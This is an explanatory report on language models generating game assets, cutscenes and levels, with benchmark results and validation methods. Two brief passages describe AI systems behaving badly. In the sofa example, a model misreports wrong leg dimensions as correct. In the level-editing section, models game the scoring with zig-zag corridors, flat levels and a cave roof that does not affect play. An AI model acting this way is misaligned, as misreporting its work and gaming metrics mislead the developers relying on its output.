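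Almost all the scripts that Opus 5.5 returned ran (99.3%), so nearly all its failures were scripts that ran but built the wrong thing. The stronger models failed most often because they misjudged the shape that the code would build. Typically, a new part overlapped its neighbour, disappeared inside it or left a gap. Weak models more often misread the request or the existing code, or wrote code that crashed.

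The judge agreed with a person on 90.4% of the checklist items in a sample. An edit has about five items, and one wrong verdict can change the result, so these percentages are approximate and the gap between the top two models means little.

Willison wrote in October that Opus 5.5 was better at 3D modelling than earlier models, and the measurements support this. On a sample of 312 of these edits, the Claude Opus models improved by 28 percentage points in the four months between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, compared with 9 points in the previous six months. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 succeeded in fewer than 4% of the requests for a new style or a surrounding scene. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 51.9% of the style requests and 76.9% of the scene requests.

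Opus 5.5 has no clear lead over OpenAI's model, though. The two succeeded on different edits, and for 82.6% of the tasks at least one of them got the edit right, so a developer whose edit fails with one model has good reason to try the other. Willison's test was slightly different, because his models built their objects from scratch, in JavaScript for the browser.

### Looking at the result, and having someone else look

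If models fail mainly because they can't foresee the shape, showing it to them should help. *3DCodeEdit* tested this on the same 312 edits, with up to eight rounds of correction. A separate reviewer, the smaller model GPT-6 Luna, wrote its own checklist from the request and examined the renders. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded.

| Help given to the model | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
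|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| It rereads its own code | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| It looks at its own renders | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| Reviewer reports which items pass | 75.6 | 81.7 |
| Reviewer also describes what is wrong | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| Same model reviews in a separate conversation | 83.0 | 83.3 |

Looking at the renders helped the models, but the strong ones seldom changed anything after checking their own work. They averaged at most 0.6 revisions, compared with at least 2.7 when they had a reviewer. Describing the faults to GPT-6.1 Sol raised its result by 20.9 percentage points, while longer reasoning got it to only 74.7% at best.

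GPT-6 Luna is much worse at editing than either of the models it reviewed, so judging an object seems easier than building it. A strong model can be reviewed by another copy of itself, but a weak one needs a better reviewer. Qwen3.8-27B reached 37.2% with its own reviews and 50.3% with GPT-6 Luna's. LL3M's critic is still a good idea, even though a single model can now do the work of most of the other agents.

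An agent also has to know which views of an object to look at. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues had seven language models rebuild 100 of the 3DCodeBench objects under four conditions. They got one picture of the object, four pictures, a camera they could move around it freely, or that camera and a way to measure the object. The similarity of Opus 5's versions to the originals rose from 0.725 with one picture to 0.748 with four, 0.871 with the camera and 0.927 with measurement, where 1 is a perfect match.

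The free camera made two of the seven models worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.753 with four pictures to 0.691 with the free camera, because the model inspected little and tended to stop early. On a sample of ten objects, its score recovered almost completely when it received the views that Claude Fable 5 had chosen.

Opus 5's score of 0.927 is a poor guide to how well it would model something new, because a developer who wants a new object has no finished one to measure. The single-picture test is closer to that situation. All seven models had to guess the object's hidden sides in that test, and six of them scored between 0.678 and 0.740.

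### Treasure chests and lion cubs

In October 2026, Fang and colleagues published a test of language models on 223 complete Blender jobs, including furniture, machines, landscapes, animals and game assets. Many of the tasks come with photographs or exact dimensions. GPT-5.6 Terra graded the results out of 100, half on a checklist and half on visual quality. In a separate check on pairs of objects, it picked the same one as most human reviewers 83% of the time.

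GPT-6 Astra scored 79.9, ahead of Opus 5 with 73.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 67.7. Astra met every requirement in 42.2% of the tasks, compared with 25.6% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was not tested, but Opus 5 scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.8.

All 13 models scored higher on game assets and other objects built by rules than on characters and animals. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.8 on the first group and 78.7 on the second. It also did well on manufactured products, with 83.9. Small differences between categories mean little, because each has different tasks and one has only nine. But the overall pattern makes sense, because a chest or a bookcase consists of simple solids, many of them repeated, and a few lines of code can place a hundred rivets. An animal's body has no obvious list of parts and measurements, and people notice at once when a face is slightly wrong.

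In one task, models had to make a treasure chest with a lid, hinges, a lock and riveted trim, using a mesh of no more than 3,000 polygons. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both met every requirement. In another, the same two models had to make a realistic lion cub. Both gave it fur and a skeleton for animation, but GPT-6 Astra's cub had distorted eyes and paws like fingers. The judge still gave it the higher score for visual quality, 53.75 out of 100 compared with 37.5 for Opus 5's cub.

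Scenes with people produced even stranger failures. Asked for two people inspecting a soybean field, GPT-6 Astra cut them out of the reference photograph and pasted them onto flat rectangles. They looked right from the chosen camera angle but disappeared when viewed from the side. This might work in a still picture, but not in a 3D game where the player can walk around them. GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to show a person lying on the grass with their shoes lined up with a distant tower. It calculated the alignment very precisely but left the body floating above the grass.

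A model can misread a request even when the shapes are simple. One request was for a sofa with wooden legs 150 mm long and brass wheels. Opus 5 made the legs 102 mm long and the wheels 48 mm high, measured the two together, and reported that the legs were correct. In many games nobody would notice the mistake, but it would show if the part had to fit another part.

None of these tests scores stylised objects, such as cartoon trees, separately from realistic ones, so the evidence on them is less direct. Fang and colleagues rated eight aspects of quality, and realism scored lowest for every model. GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.6 out of 10 for realism and 7.9 for completeness. A game with a simple, cartoonish look needs less realism, so it is probably a better choice for a developer who plans to have a model make the art by scripting Blender.

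## What turns generated art and sound into assets an engine can use?

Language models that script Blender are better at making a treasure chest than a human character. A developer who wants a human character can instead use a neural 3D generator, but it produces a static mesh. A person or program still has to make the mesh fast to render, give it a skeleton so it can be animated, and fit it into the game.

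### How Sumiro got its traveller

Sumiro is a 3D browser game that looks like a Japanese ink-wash painting, in which a traveller in a straw hat climbs, solves puzzles, meets enemies and collects scrolls. A developer called Shikhar posted it on X on 4 November 2026, writing, "I made a full original game in 24 hours using AI" (post reproduced in PCGURU's *Vége a hagyományos játékfejlesztésnek?*, 2026). *Man creates playable 3D adventure game in just 24 hours using AI* (Edwards, 2026) covers the rest of his account.

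Shikhar first generated a video with Flux 3 Max, which set the look of the world and its hero, a traveller. He rebuilt the scenery in Blender, using screenshots from the video as a guide, and put everything together in Three.js. He made the traveller by generating four views with GPT Image and turning them into a 3D model with Tripo, a commercial 3D generator. Claude Opus 5.5 helped add animations and cloth physics. Claude Code coordinated several agents that built and checked different parts of the game in parallel.

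Shikhar tested a prototype before he made the levels. GPT Image then drew up to eight pictures of each level as a guide for the 3D version. He played the levels repeatedly, reported bugs and had the agents fix them before he moved on. Agents working alone rarely play their own games, so this testing may have been his most important contribution.

The 24-hour figure is his own. He posted a second version on 7 November, so the game now online may contain more than a day's work.

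### From four pictures to a mesh

The four pictures have to agree. If the hat is wider from the side than from the front, no single 3D hat can match both. The pose matters too, because if the character's arms hang down, a generator can fuse a sleeve to the body, and the cloth then stretches between them when the arm goes up. The vendor Cinevva (2026) gave the generator Hunyuan3D a picture of a character in a T-pose, with her arms straight out, and still described the resulting 3D model as recognisable but "Not game-ready".

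One requirement is clean topology. Around an elbow, the polygons should form rings so that the surface folds where the arm bends. A mesh with randomly arranged polygons can look fine in a still picture but crumple when the character moves. If the mesh has holes or back-to-front polygons, the player may see straight through a sleeve, because engines usually draw only the front of each polygon.

The mesh also has to stay within a polygon budget, because the engine redraws it on every frame. Too many polygons make the game stutter, especially on a phone. *AssetGen* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator made at Meta that first produces a very dense shape, then simplifies it and removes the polygons nobody can see. The generator saves the lost detail in a normal map, an image that records which way each point of the original surface faced. The engine uses this map to shade a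 flat sleeve as if it had folds. Customuse, a company that sells AI tools for game art, points out that dirty-looking seams appear in the game if the map doesn't line up with the mesh.

Colour requires another step, called UV unwrapping, in which a program cuts the surface into pieces and lays them flat, like a sewing pattern. If two pieces overlap, they share the same paint, so a stain on the sleeve also appears on the hat. AssetGen unwraps the surface in about 2.6 seconds. It then paints ten views of the object, projects them onto the flat pieces and fills in hidden spots, such as an armpit, from the surface nearby.

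AssetGen's whole process takes about 30 seconds, while four unnamed commercial generators took 100 to 180 seconds. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues timed each commercial generator only five times, through its website, where requests may have queued. AssetGen also doesn't do the hardest parts of making a character. It produces no skeleton or animation, and simplifying a dense mesh doesn't create the rings of edges that an elbow needs to bend properly.

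### Shadows that stay in the paint

A picture of the traveller probably shows a shadow under his hat. If the generator copies that shadow into the texture, his face stays dark even when he looks up at a lantern. Engines calculate the light themselves, so they work best with separate images for a surface's own colour, its roughness and how metallic it is.

In April 2026, Wu, Lou and colleagues surveyed the research on each of these steps in *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds*. They found only five datasets with complete materials, all far smaller than the largest collection of 3D objects, which has 10.2 million, so generators have few good examples to learn from. According to *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026), some generators, including CLAY, do produce separate material images. But Wu, Lou and colleagues found no widely accepted test of how well a generator separates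 colour from light.

AssetGen makes only a colour texture, with some soft shading deliberately painted in, because that suits phones. A game like Sumiro can probably use the same approach, since an ink-wash style doesn't depend on realistic light.

### Bones, weights and a twisted wrist

To move, the traveller needs a skeleton of connected bones inside the mesh. Each point on the surface also needs skin weights, which determine how strongly each bone pulls it. A point at the wrist might belong half to the forearm and half to the hand:

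new position = 0.5 × (position if it followed the forearm) + 0.5 × (position if it followed the hand)

This works well for small movements. But if the hand twists by a quarter turn, the average of the two positions lies inside the arm, and the wrist becomes 29% thinner. After half a turn, the two positions are on opposite sides of the arm, so their average is at its centre and the wrist shrinks to a point, like the twisted end of a sweet wrapper. Artists prevent this by adding bones that spread the twist along the arm.

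Wu, Lou and colleagues describe two main ways to automate this step for ordinary meshes. Some methods start from a standard human body that already has a skeleton and weights. They work immediately for a person in close-fitting clothes, but produce the sweet-wrapper fault when a long skirt or coat inherits the body's weights. Other methods, such as RigNet, predict a skeleton for any shape, including monsters. The usual test for these predictive methods covers few kinds of skeleton and doesn't check how the surface deforms in motion, so a good score is weak evidence that a character will look right when it runs. The traveller has cloth physics, which can help with loose clothing because the fabric doesn't have to follow the bones exactly.

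Even with a good mesh, animation can fail. If the code moves the character two metres in the time its legs cover one, the feet slide over the ground. An animation made for another skeleton may not play at all if the bones have different names. The traveller in Shikhar's footage moves a little stiffly, but Shikhar explained that Claude was controlling the character, so the clip is a poor test of the animations.

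### Fitting the character into the level

Engines usually use a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, to detect a character's collisions, because checking every polygon would be slow. The traveller's straw hat makes the capsule's width hard to choose. A capsule as wide as the hat stops him at doorways he should fit through, while one as wide as his body lets the brim pass through walls. In scenery, a simple collision shape wrapped tightly around an arch also fills the opening, so the player can't walk through.

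A game needs simpler versions of a character's model to show at a distance, since the traveller may be only 20 pixels tall on the far side of a valley. Drawing every character in full detail slows down a crowded scene, but if the simpler versions are badly made, his outline visibly jumps as he approaches. *PolyFlow* (2026) presents a generator that lets the user choose the number of corner points in a model in advance. With only 250 points, it still made a recognisable tree, using most of them for the trunk and the outline of the leaves.

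The file can also cause trouble. The common GLB and FBX formats can hold a mesh together with its skeleton and animations, but the older OBJ format can't store bones, so a character saved that way loses its skeleton and can't move its limbs. An importer that reads metres as centimetres shrinks a 1.7-metre traveller to 1.7 centimetres. If the model's reference point is at his waist instead of his feet, he stands waist-deep in the ground.

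By April 2026, systems such as Hunyuan3D Studio could clean up a mesh, unwrap it, make its materials and give it a basic skeleton in one process. Wu, Lou and colleagues found that no automated system also made collision shapes, simpler versions of the mesh and physics values such as weight and friction, so people still had to supply these. One of the survey's authors works at Tencent, which makes Hunyuan3D, and had little reason to exaggerate the system's gaps. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Unreal can calculate simpler versions and rough collision shapes itself. A coding agent can also add a capsule as the collision shape in a few lines of code, but it then has to test whether the traveller fits through the door.

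### Tripo's claims and the available tests

In its sponsored article *The Teapot Test, Reimagined* (2026), Tripo AI promises meshes "you can drop straight into Unity", with clean topology and no manual cleanup, but gives no test results. It describes a live demonstration that won Best in Show at the graphics conference SIGGRAPH, in which the audience typed requests and the system produced textured models with skeletons within seconds. The company can't cherry-pick live requests as easily as finished examples, but a model that moves well on stage may still have too many polygons or a messy surface.

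Outside tests offer developers little help. Wu, Lou and colleagues ran one photograph through eight generators and found that the four commercial ones, including Tripo V2.5, generally produced better shapes and finer detail than the four open ones. But a test on one object can't show how reliable a generator is, and a model with a good shape can still have bad topology. Wu, Lou and colleagues also found that researchers almost never asked technical artists to estimate how long a generated model would take to clean up, which is what a developer most needs to know.

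Researchers who do measure topology often have to rely on opinion. In March 2026, *Mesh-Pro* (2026) had technical artists rank meshes and score them from 1 to 5, because no good automatic measure existed. *PostMesh* (2026) considered a study with artists too expensive and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Claude preferred the *PostMesh* meshes to the closest rival's in 62.5% of comparisons, but with only 60 objects this lead could be due to chance. The judge in *TriFlow* (2026) sees each object from only one side, so it can miss a hole in the back.

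### Which parts the language model made

Pipelines like Shikhar's divide the work in different ways. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, describes a pipeline for a character in a Godot game.

| Job | Sumiro | Atlas Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the character | Flux 3 Max, GPT Image | Midjourney, Nano Banana 2 |
| Mesh | Tripo | Seed 3D |
| Skeleton | Not reported | Mixamo |
| Animation | Claude Opus 5.5 helped | Mixamo |
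| Assembly | Agents in Claude Code | Claude, working in Blender |

Mixamo is an online service that adds a skeleton and ready-made movements such as walking and jumping. In Atlas Cloud's pipeline, Claude imports the character, connects its materials, lines it up and exports it. The face and the walk therefore show how well the other tools work, while a missing texture or a character facing backwards would probably be Claude's error. For Sumiro, Edwards doesn't explain whether Claude wrote the traveller's movements from scratch or adapted existing ones, which would be much easier.

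Browser games without outside art are a better test of the language model alone. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI*, describes games in which the model wrote the shapes, the textures and sometimes the music as code. By contrast, Willison (2026) noted in *Moonlight & Mayhem* that GPT-5.6 Sol's version of the raccoon game used textures from the image generator gpt-image-2. He thought that version was much better than Claude Fable 5's, but its looks are partly due to the image generator.

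The language model can also check how the parts look together. A developer's *Show HN* post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, describes Claude Code instructions for making Godot games. A separate checker receives screenshots of the running game, without the code, and compares them with a generated picture of how the game should look. It catches floating objects, surfaces that flicker because they occupy the same place, and plants in neat rows where they should look wild.

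### Sprites and buttons

Characters in a 2D game don't need a mesh or skeleton, but they have to look consistent from one picture to the next. A sprite is a picture that the game moves around the screen, and a walk might use eight of them in quick succession. An image generator that draws each one separately can make a character's hat slightly wider in the third picture, so the hat seems to pulse as the character walks. If the feet are at different heights from picture to picture, the whole figure bobs up and down.

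The frames of a 2D character's animation usually sit in a grid on one large image called a sprite sheet, which the game cuts into equal cells. If a drawing crosses the edge of its cell, part of it briefly appears beside the character in a neighboring frame. A language model can write a program that cuts out the figures and lines up their feet, but the program can't fix a hat that changes shape between frames. A more reliable method is to animate one 3D model and save a picture of each step, so the hat stays the same in every frame.

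An interface button needs matching images for its idle, pressed and unavailable states, and its corners must keep their shape when the button gets wider. If the image generator draws the label into the picture, translating or correcting the label requires a new picture, so the code should add the text instead. Even with the images supplied, agents solved only a third of GameDevBench's 2D graphics tasks, which suggests that better image generators would fix only part of the problem.

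### Music and sound effects

A language model can write music as code that plays notes while the game runs, as in the raccoon game, or call a separate sound generator. In World Labs' *AI-Native 3D Pipelines with fal*, Claude Code runs the workflow and a generator from ElevenLabs makes background noise and sounds for individual objects.

A good recording can still sound wrong in a game, and screenshots won't show the fault. Background music has to repeat without a click or gap where the end meets the beginning. A footstep should play when the foot touches the ground, so the code has to link it to the right moment of the animation. Browsers usually block sound until the player clicks or presses a key, so a game that starts its music earlier may stay silent.

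Shikhar said that music was the weakest part of Sumiro and that he hadn't had enough time for it within the 24 hours. He has since begun experimenting with music generators.

### Cutscenes in Unreal

A cutscene is a short film inside a game that needs all these assets to work together. In Unreal, it is a timeline with separate tracks for each character's body, voice and face, and another for the camera. *Cutscene Agent* (He, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to fill in these timelines from a script.

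The models chose characters and body movements from a library and decided where everyone stood, what they did, when they did it and which camera to use. One outside service generated the speech, and another turned it into facial movements. Models are bad at placing characters by coordinates and may put two friends far apart for an intimate talk. The tools therefore accept instructions such as "2 meters in front of Alice", and Unreal calculates the position. For an over-the-shoulder shot, the program places the camera using the character's bones.

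In March 2026, the team tested eight models on 65 scripts with one to three characters. A program counted how many of the necessary steps each model carried out and how much of the scene had a camera assigned. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 25 finished videos from each of seven models on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Necessary steps done | Scene with a camera | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 50.2 |
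| GPT-5.4 | 95.7% | 93.5% | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 89.5% | 41.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.8% | 73.9% | 30.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.5% | 89.3% | 30.0 |
| GLM-5 | 93.1% | 77.3% | 28.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 90.9% | 74.8% | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 56.6% | 66.2% | – |

A one-minute scene by Kimi K2.5 would typically have no assigned camera for about 16 seconds. The most common fault was leaving out a step, such as the facial movements for a line of dialogue. Some models also asked for characters or animations that didn't exist. Scenes with three characters were the hardest.

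Opus 4.6 made almost no technical mistakes but got only half the marks for quality. Its lowest mark was for following the script, 10.8 out of 25, even though it completed every necessary step. The library may be partly responsible, because a model can't show a character slamming a door if the library doesn't include that movement. Scores varied most for camera work, from 4.4 to 13.2 out of 25, and the weaker models often kept to a fixed wide shot.

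He, Pang and colleagues consider the judge strict and trust the ranking more than the scores. They didn't have people rate the videos, and much stronger models have come out since March. The system handles only conversations so far, not fights or crowds. But because it produces an ordinary Unreal timeline instead of a finished video, an animator can correct a bad camera angle or a late gesture without remaking the whole scene.

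## Can language models design levels that can be finished?

A level is one part of a game, with its own walls, enemies, objects and goal. These depend on one another, so one misplaced wall can make the exit unreachable even when nothing is missing.

A language model can make levels in two ways. It can write the layout itself, usually as a grid of text in which each character stands for one square, or it can write a program that generates layouts, like the one that built the dungeons in *Rogue* (1980). People can read and correct a grid easily, but the model has to write a new one for every level. A program is harder to get right, but once finished it can make thousands of levels on the player's computer without calling the model again.

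Grids are an awkward format for a language model. Todd, Earle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Level Generation Through Large Language Models* that models process text in a line, while a level has at least two dimensions. In a level 32 squares wide, the square below the player comes 33 characters after the player, counting the line break. Togelius (2026) adds in *Agentic Procedural Content Generation* that models miscount objects such as players and keys, and can't check whether a clear path connects two points. Ordinary programs can easily count objects and check paths.

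### A Sokoban level with one moved wall

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but can't pull them. In the two levels below, `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` a box, `.` the goal and `-` empty floor.

```
Solvable     Impossible

#####        #####
##-.#        ##-.#
#@$-#        #@$-#
##--#        #-#-#
#####        #####
```

The two levels differ only in the fourth row, where one wall has moved a square to the right. Both have one player, one box and one goal, so a program that only counts objects would accept both.

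A breadth-first search distinguishes the solvable level from the unsolvable one. It tries every possible move from the start, then every move from each resulting position, skipping positions it has already seen. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that a position consists of the player's square and the squares of all the boxes. The search of the solvable level is short enough to write out.

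| Moves | New positions | What the player can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Start |
| 1 | 1 | Push the box right, the only possible move |
| 2 | 3 | Step up, down or back to the left |
| 3 | 2 | Reach the square above the box or the one below it |
| 4 | 2 | Push the box down into a corner, or up onto the goal |

The solution is right, down, right, up. In the other level, the moved wall stops the player from getting below the box. The player can still push the box down into the corner, but can't move it after that. The search finds 13 positions in total, none with the box on the goal, which proves that the level is impossible.

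Larger levels have too many positions to search completely, so researchers limit the search. Todd and colleagues stopped after 150,000 steps and counted any level still unsolved as unsolvable, so they may have rejected some levels that had a solution. For games with running and jumping, researchers usually have a program play the level, but it may fail only because it plays badly. *ScriptDoctor* (2025) applied automatic play to whole puzzle games that language models had written.

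A generator can also avoid unsolvable levels by working backwards. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) starts with every box on a goal and pulls the boxes away. The player can then solve the level by reversing those pulls.

### How many attempts a level takes

With a reliable check, a developer can throw away bad levels and have the model try again. Suppose a share *p* of its levels is solvable and each attempt is independent. The average number of attempts, *N*, is one plus, if that attempt fails, another *N*:

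N = 1 + (1 − p)N, so N = 1/p

The loop needs two attempts on average if half the levels are solvable, and 50 if only 2% are. The formula underestimates the number of attempts for a model that keeps repeating the same mistake, because its attempts aren't independent. Each extra requirement also lowers *p*, since a level then has to meet that requirement as well as be solvable.

### Solvable, new, varied and as requested

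Todd and colleagues used four measures that are still common. Playability is the share of levels that are valid and solvable. Novelty is the share that differ from every level in the training data, and diversity is the share that differ from one another. Accuracy is the share that match the request.

They decided whether two levels differed by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other, with a threshold of five. The two Sokoban levels above are only two changes apart, so this rule treats them as the same level even though one is impossible. Other measures compare how the levels play. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) counts distinct solutions as well as exact duplicates.

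It can also be hard to measure whether a level matches the request. If the request is for two keys and one locked door, a program can easily count them, but both keys might be behind the door. The search for a route to the exit therefore also has to track what the player is carrying. It should then run again with the door replaced by a wall. If it still finds a route, the player can finish the level without opening the door.

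*The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025) combines similar measures in one program for comparing generators. It has 12 problems, including mazes, platform levels and buildings, and scores quality, diversity and controllability (how closely the output matches settings such as the number of enemies). Khalifa and colleagues warn that a perfect score means only that a generator has solved their version of the problem.

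### Early results on Sokoban and Super Mario

In 2023, Todd and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 438,000 Sokoban levels. Of the levels it then generated, 54% were solvable. A copy that had not been trained on ordinary text reached 60%, so general knowledge of language does not seem to have helped. When the request specified the length of the solution, GPT-2 came within five moves 17% of the time, no better than chance. Of those levels, 14% were solvable, new, different from one another and of the right length, so a program that generated levels until one met all four criteria would have needed about seven attempts for each success.

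GPT-3 learned from only 282 levels made by a person. Of the levels it generated, 88% were solvable but only 9% were new, so the model was mostly copying. Adding flipped and rotated versions of the same levels to its training raised these figures to 93% solvable and 70% new.

*MarioGPT* (2023) did the same for Super Mario levels. A game-playing program finished 88.4% of 250 levels, compared with about 31% for the best older method. The model also predicted the player's path through each level. On average, this path was 1.15 squares from the program's path in playable levels and 4.56 squares from it in unplayable ones. The predicted paths tended to stay in the air too long, as if gravity were weak.

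### Giving the model a tape measure

By 2026, researchers could use general-purpose models instead of training one on thousands of levels. In *Agentic PCG*, Jiang, Earle and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these models tools for editing levels from the benchmark. Each model receives the level as text, along with measurements such as the length of the shortest path. It can place single squares, draw walls or call older generators, including one that carves mazes. A program then measures the result and normally keeps the change only if the score improves.

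The table shows five of the eight models on two of the games. Quality is an average of partial marks for meeting fixed targets, so it isn't the share of solvable levels. Diversity and control are based only on the solvable levels.

| Model | Maze quality | Maze diversity | Mario quality | Mario diversity | Mario control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
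| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | 0.994 | 0.30 | 0.996 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.990 | 0.35 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.833 | 0.45 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, had the highest quality score for Mario. The quality test is too easy to separate good models from weak ones, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 would have almost no room to improve on it. The control scores are lower because the targets changed from level to level. Even a request for a short Mario level with exactly five jumps and three defeated enemies is hard to satisfy.

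In a third game, *Lode Runner*, every model scored between 0.23 and 0.26 for quality. The player has to collect gold using ladders and ropes, and the models usually made all the gold reachable. They lost marks mainly because the benchmark compares the player's route with routes from a small set of human-made levels. Jiang and colleagues doubt that this measures quality well, and an unusual route does not obviously make a level worse.

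The models also scored well with dull levels. The maze task rewards a long shortest path, and the large models produced a single zig-zag corridor, which is the ideal layout for that score. It can always be finished, but the player never has to choose a direction. Their Mario levels were mostly flat, with bottomless pits to force the required jumps.

Requests in plain English had mixed results. A request for a dungeon with a branching path produced real choices between routes. When asked for an underground cave full of enemies, the agent put a roof high above an ordinary flat level, where it didn't affect play. The scoring program may have encouraged such shortcuts, because it accepted or rejected edits based only on their scores.

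### Writing the generator instead

Language models' first level generators were crude. In an example from *From Code to Play* (2024), a language model wrote a simple program that placed walls at random, and the resulting maze scored 18 for the length of its longest shortest path. A more sophisticated program, also written by a language model, scored 38, while a conventional search that adjusted the maze directly scored 54.

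In *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) used evolution to improve programs that generate levels. GLM 5.2 starts with a program that does almost nothing and rewrites it 50 times, sometimes combining two earlier versions. The system runs each new program 30 times and averages three scores: the share of levels that are fully valid, their average quality and their diversity. Programs that score higher are more likely to be used as the starting point for later ones. One run took about two and a half hours and cost about $25. The finished generator doesn't need a language model to make levels.

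In half of the 160 runs, the system also collected useful functions from the best programs, so that later programs could call them. This raised the average final score in all eight comparisons, which covered four games with and without a ready-made set of functions. Many runs produced functions that ensure a level has exactly one player, correct the number of objects, check what the player can reach and move anything the player can't reach. Togelius listed these same faults in levels that models write directly, so models can write programs to find and repair faults that they can't reliably spot in a grid themselves.

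The scores here also miss some flaws. For the platform game *Dangerous Dave*, the diversity score depends only on the player's route, so the best generator could score well even if its levels looked much alike.

### Rooms, gaps and floating chairs

Most systems for designing 3D levels avoid having the language model write every coordinate. In *WorldGen* (2025), the model turns a request into settings for a conventional generator, which builds a rough version of the level from blocks. Standard software then works out which surfaces a character can walk on. Yin and colleagues' agents similarly use Unreal's layout tools, for instance to spread trees over a forest floor and then place rocks between them.

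A program can use a flood fill to check whether a player can get around a room. It divides the floor into small squares, marks those under furniture as blocked, and spreads outwards from the door through the unblocked squares. *MAGIC* (Fan, Fung and colleagues, 2026) used this method on furnished rooms from 100 test cases and measured how much of the free floor the fill reached.

| System | Free floor reached | Floor covered by objects |
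|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 87.2% | 10.1% |
| Holodeck, an earlier room generator | 85.5% | 39.7% |
| MAGIC, which checks and retries | 99.5% | 28.0% |

GPT-4.1 on its own left rooms nearly empty but blocked off more of the floor than MAGIC, which used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with a checking loop. The loop therefore mattered more than the choice of model. Both models date from April 2025, so a current one would probably do better without the loop. When a test program walked through MAGIC's finished Unity projects from the starting point, it could reach about 95% of the doors and other exits.

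An average like 87.2% doesn't show how many rooms were unusable. A closed-off corner behind a sofa does no harm, but a blocked exit makes the level impossible to finish. *Closing the Loop* (2026) divides the largest connected area by all the free space, so a room could score 95% with its exit in the other 5%. The paper therefore adds a separate measure for the objects that matter to the task.

A flood fill can also pass through gaps that are too narrow for the character. Fan and colleagues used squares 0.05 units wide, or five centimetres at Unity's usual scale, and a human character can't fit through a gap that narrow. The usual fix is to extend every obstacle outward by half the character's width. Jumps need a separate calculation. A character that runs at 6 metres a second and stays in the air for 0.7 seconds can cross 4.2 metres, so a 5-metre gap between two roofs is impossible even if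 it looks fine in a picture.

Researchers have several tests for objects that float or overlap. *NaLA* (2026) leaves out objects that hang from walls and ceilings, then counts an object as supported if it stands on the floor or on another supported object. Its collision score gives more weight to large objects, because two overlapping wardrobes are worse than two overlapping cups. *SceneBloom* (2026) instead runs a physics simulation for two seconds, in which floating objects fall and overlapping objects are pushed apart. An object passes if it moves no more than 10 centimetres and turns no more than 0.1 radians (about six degrees).

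Judging how a level looks can't replace these tests. *SceneAgent* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used several agents to build outdoor and indoor game scenes from 69 descriptions. People preferred these scenes to those of five other systems in 78% to 89% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. But they saw only still pictures, and Li and colleagues say these judgments don't test whether the objects are stable or a player can get through.

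A floor plan can also miss problems with sight lines. Players will wander if a wall hides both the exit and every clue to it, even if a path to the exit exists. A program can draw straight lines from the player's eye level to a landmark and check whether anything blocks them. The designer still has to decide what the player should see first, since the level may be meant to hide the exit.

### From a level that works to a good one

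A good level also needs pacing, which is the way it alternates danger, discovery and rest. *A Database-Driven Framework for 3D Level Generation with LLMs* (2025) controls pacing partly through the order in which the player finds keys and opens locks. The evidence comes from simulated players, so it covers how long each stage takes but not whether a person would get bored.

Good levels often teach a skill before testing it. For example, a designer might put a safe floor under the first gap and spikes under the next. The adjustable targets in Jiang and colleagues' Mario tests are the numbers of jumps, coins and defeated enemies. A level could meet all three targets and still put its hardest jump at the start. A program could check the order, but somebody would first have to specify which skills the game teaches and which obstacles need them.

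There is more evidence on difficulty, and it suggests that models are poor at estimating it in advance. *Beyond Asking* (2026) found that two levels drafted for the same difficulty could play very differently, because the model could only roughly estimate how many enemies the target required. The remedy was to measure each level's difficulty by having the same unchanging bot play it, and then to edit the level. But the people in the study played the unedited drafts, so the study doesn't show whether the corrected levels would have felt right to them.

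A bot or model can be a poor stand-in for a person. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared which puzzles people and models found hard, across five kinds of puzzle. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.59 for a GPT model, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. For mazes alone, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.74. A model could therefore help rank puzzles roughly by difficulty, but it is likely to misplace some badly. Agreement would probably be lower for action games, because their difficulty also depends on human reflexes.

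Numerical balance concerns values such as prices, damage and the cost of an army. *RuleSmith* (2026) has language models play both sides of a small strategy game while a separate program adjusts the numbers to make the contest fairer. This needs many matches, because even two equal sides will split 20 matches 13 to 7 or worse about a quarter of the time. The result is fair only for players like those models, so one side may still be far too strong if people discover a strategy that the models never try.

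## Can agents find faults and improve a game over several rounds?

The first version of a game usually has faults, and someone has to find them, fix them and decide what to improve next. Agents that build games alone rarely play them, so they do little of this work. Several research teams have tested these skills separately by giving agents broken games to repair or working games to improve, with different amounts of help.

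### Bugs on a list and bugs left to find

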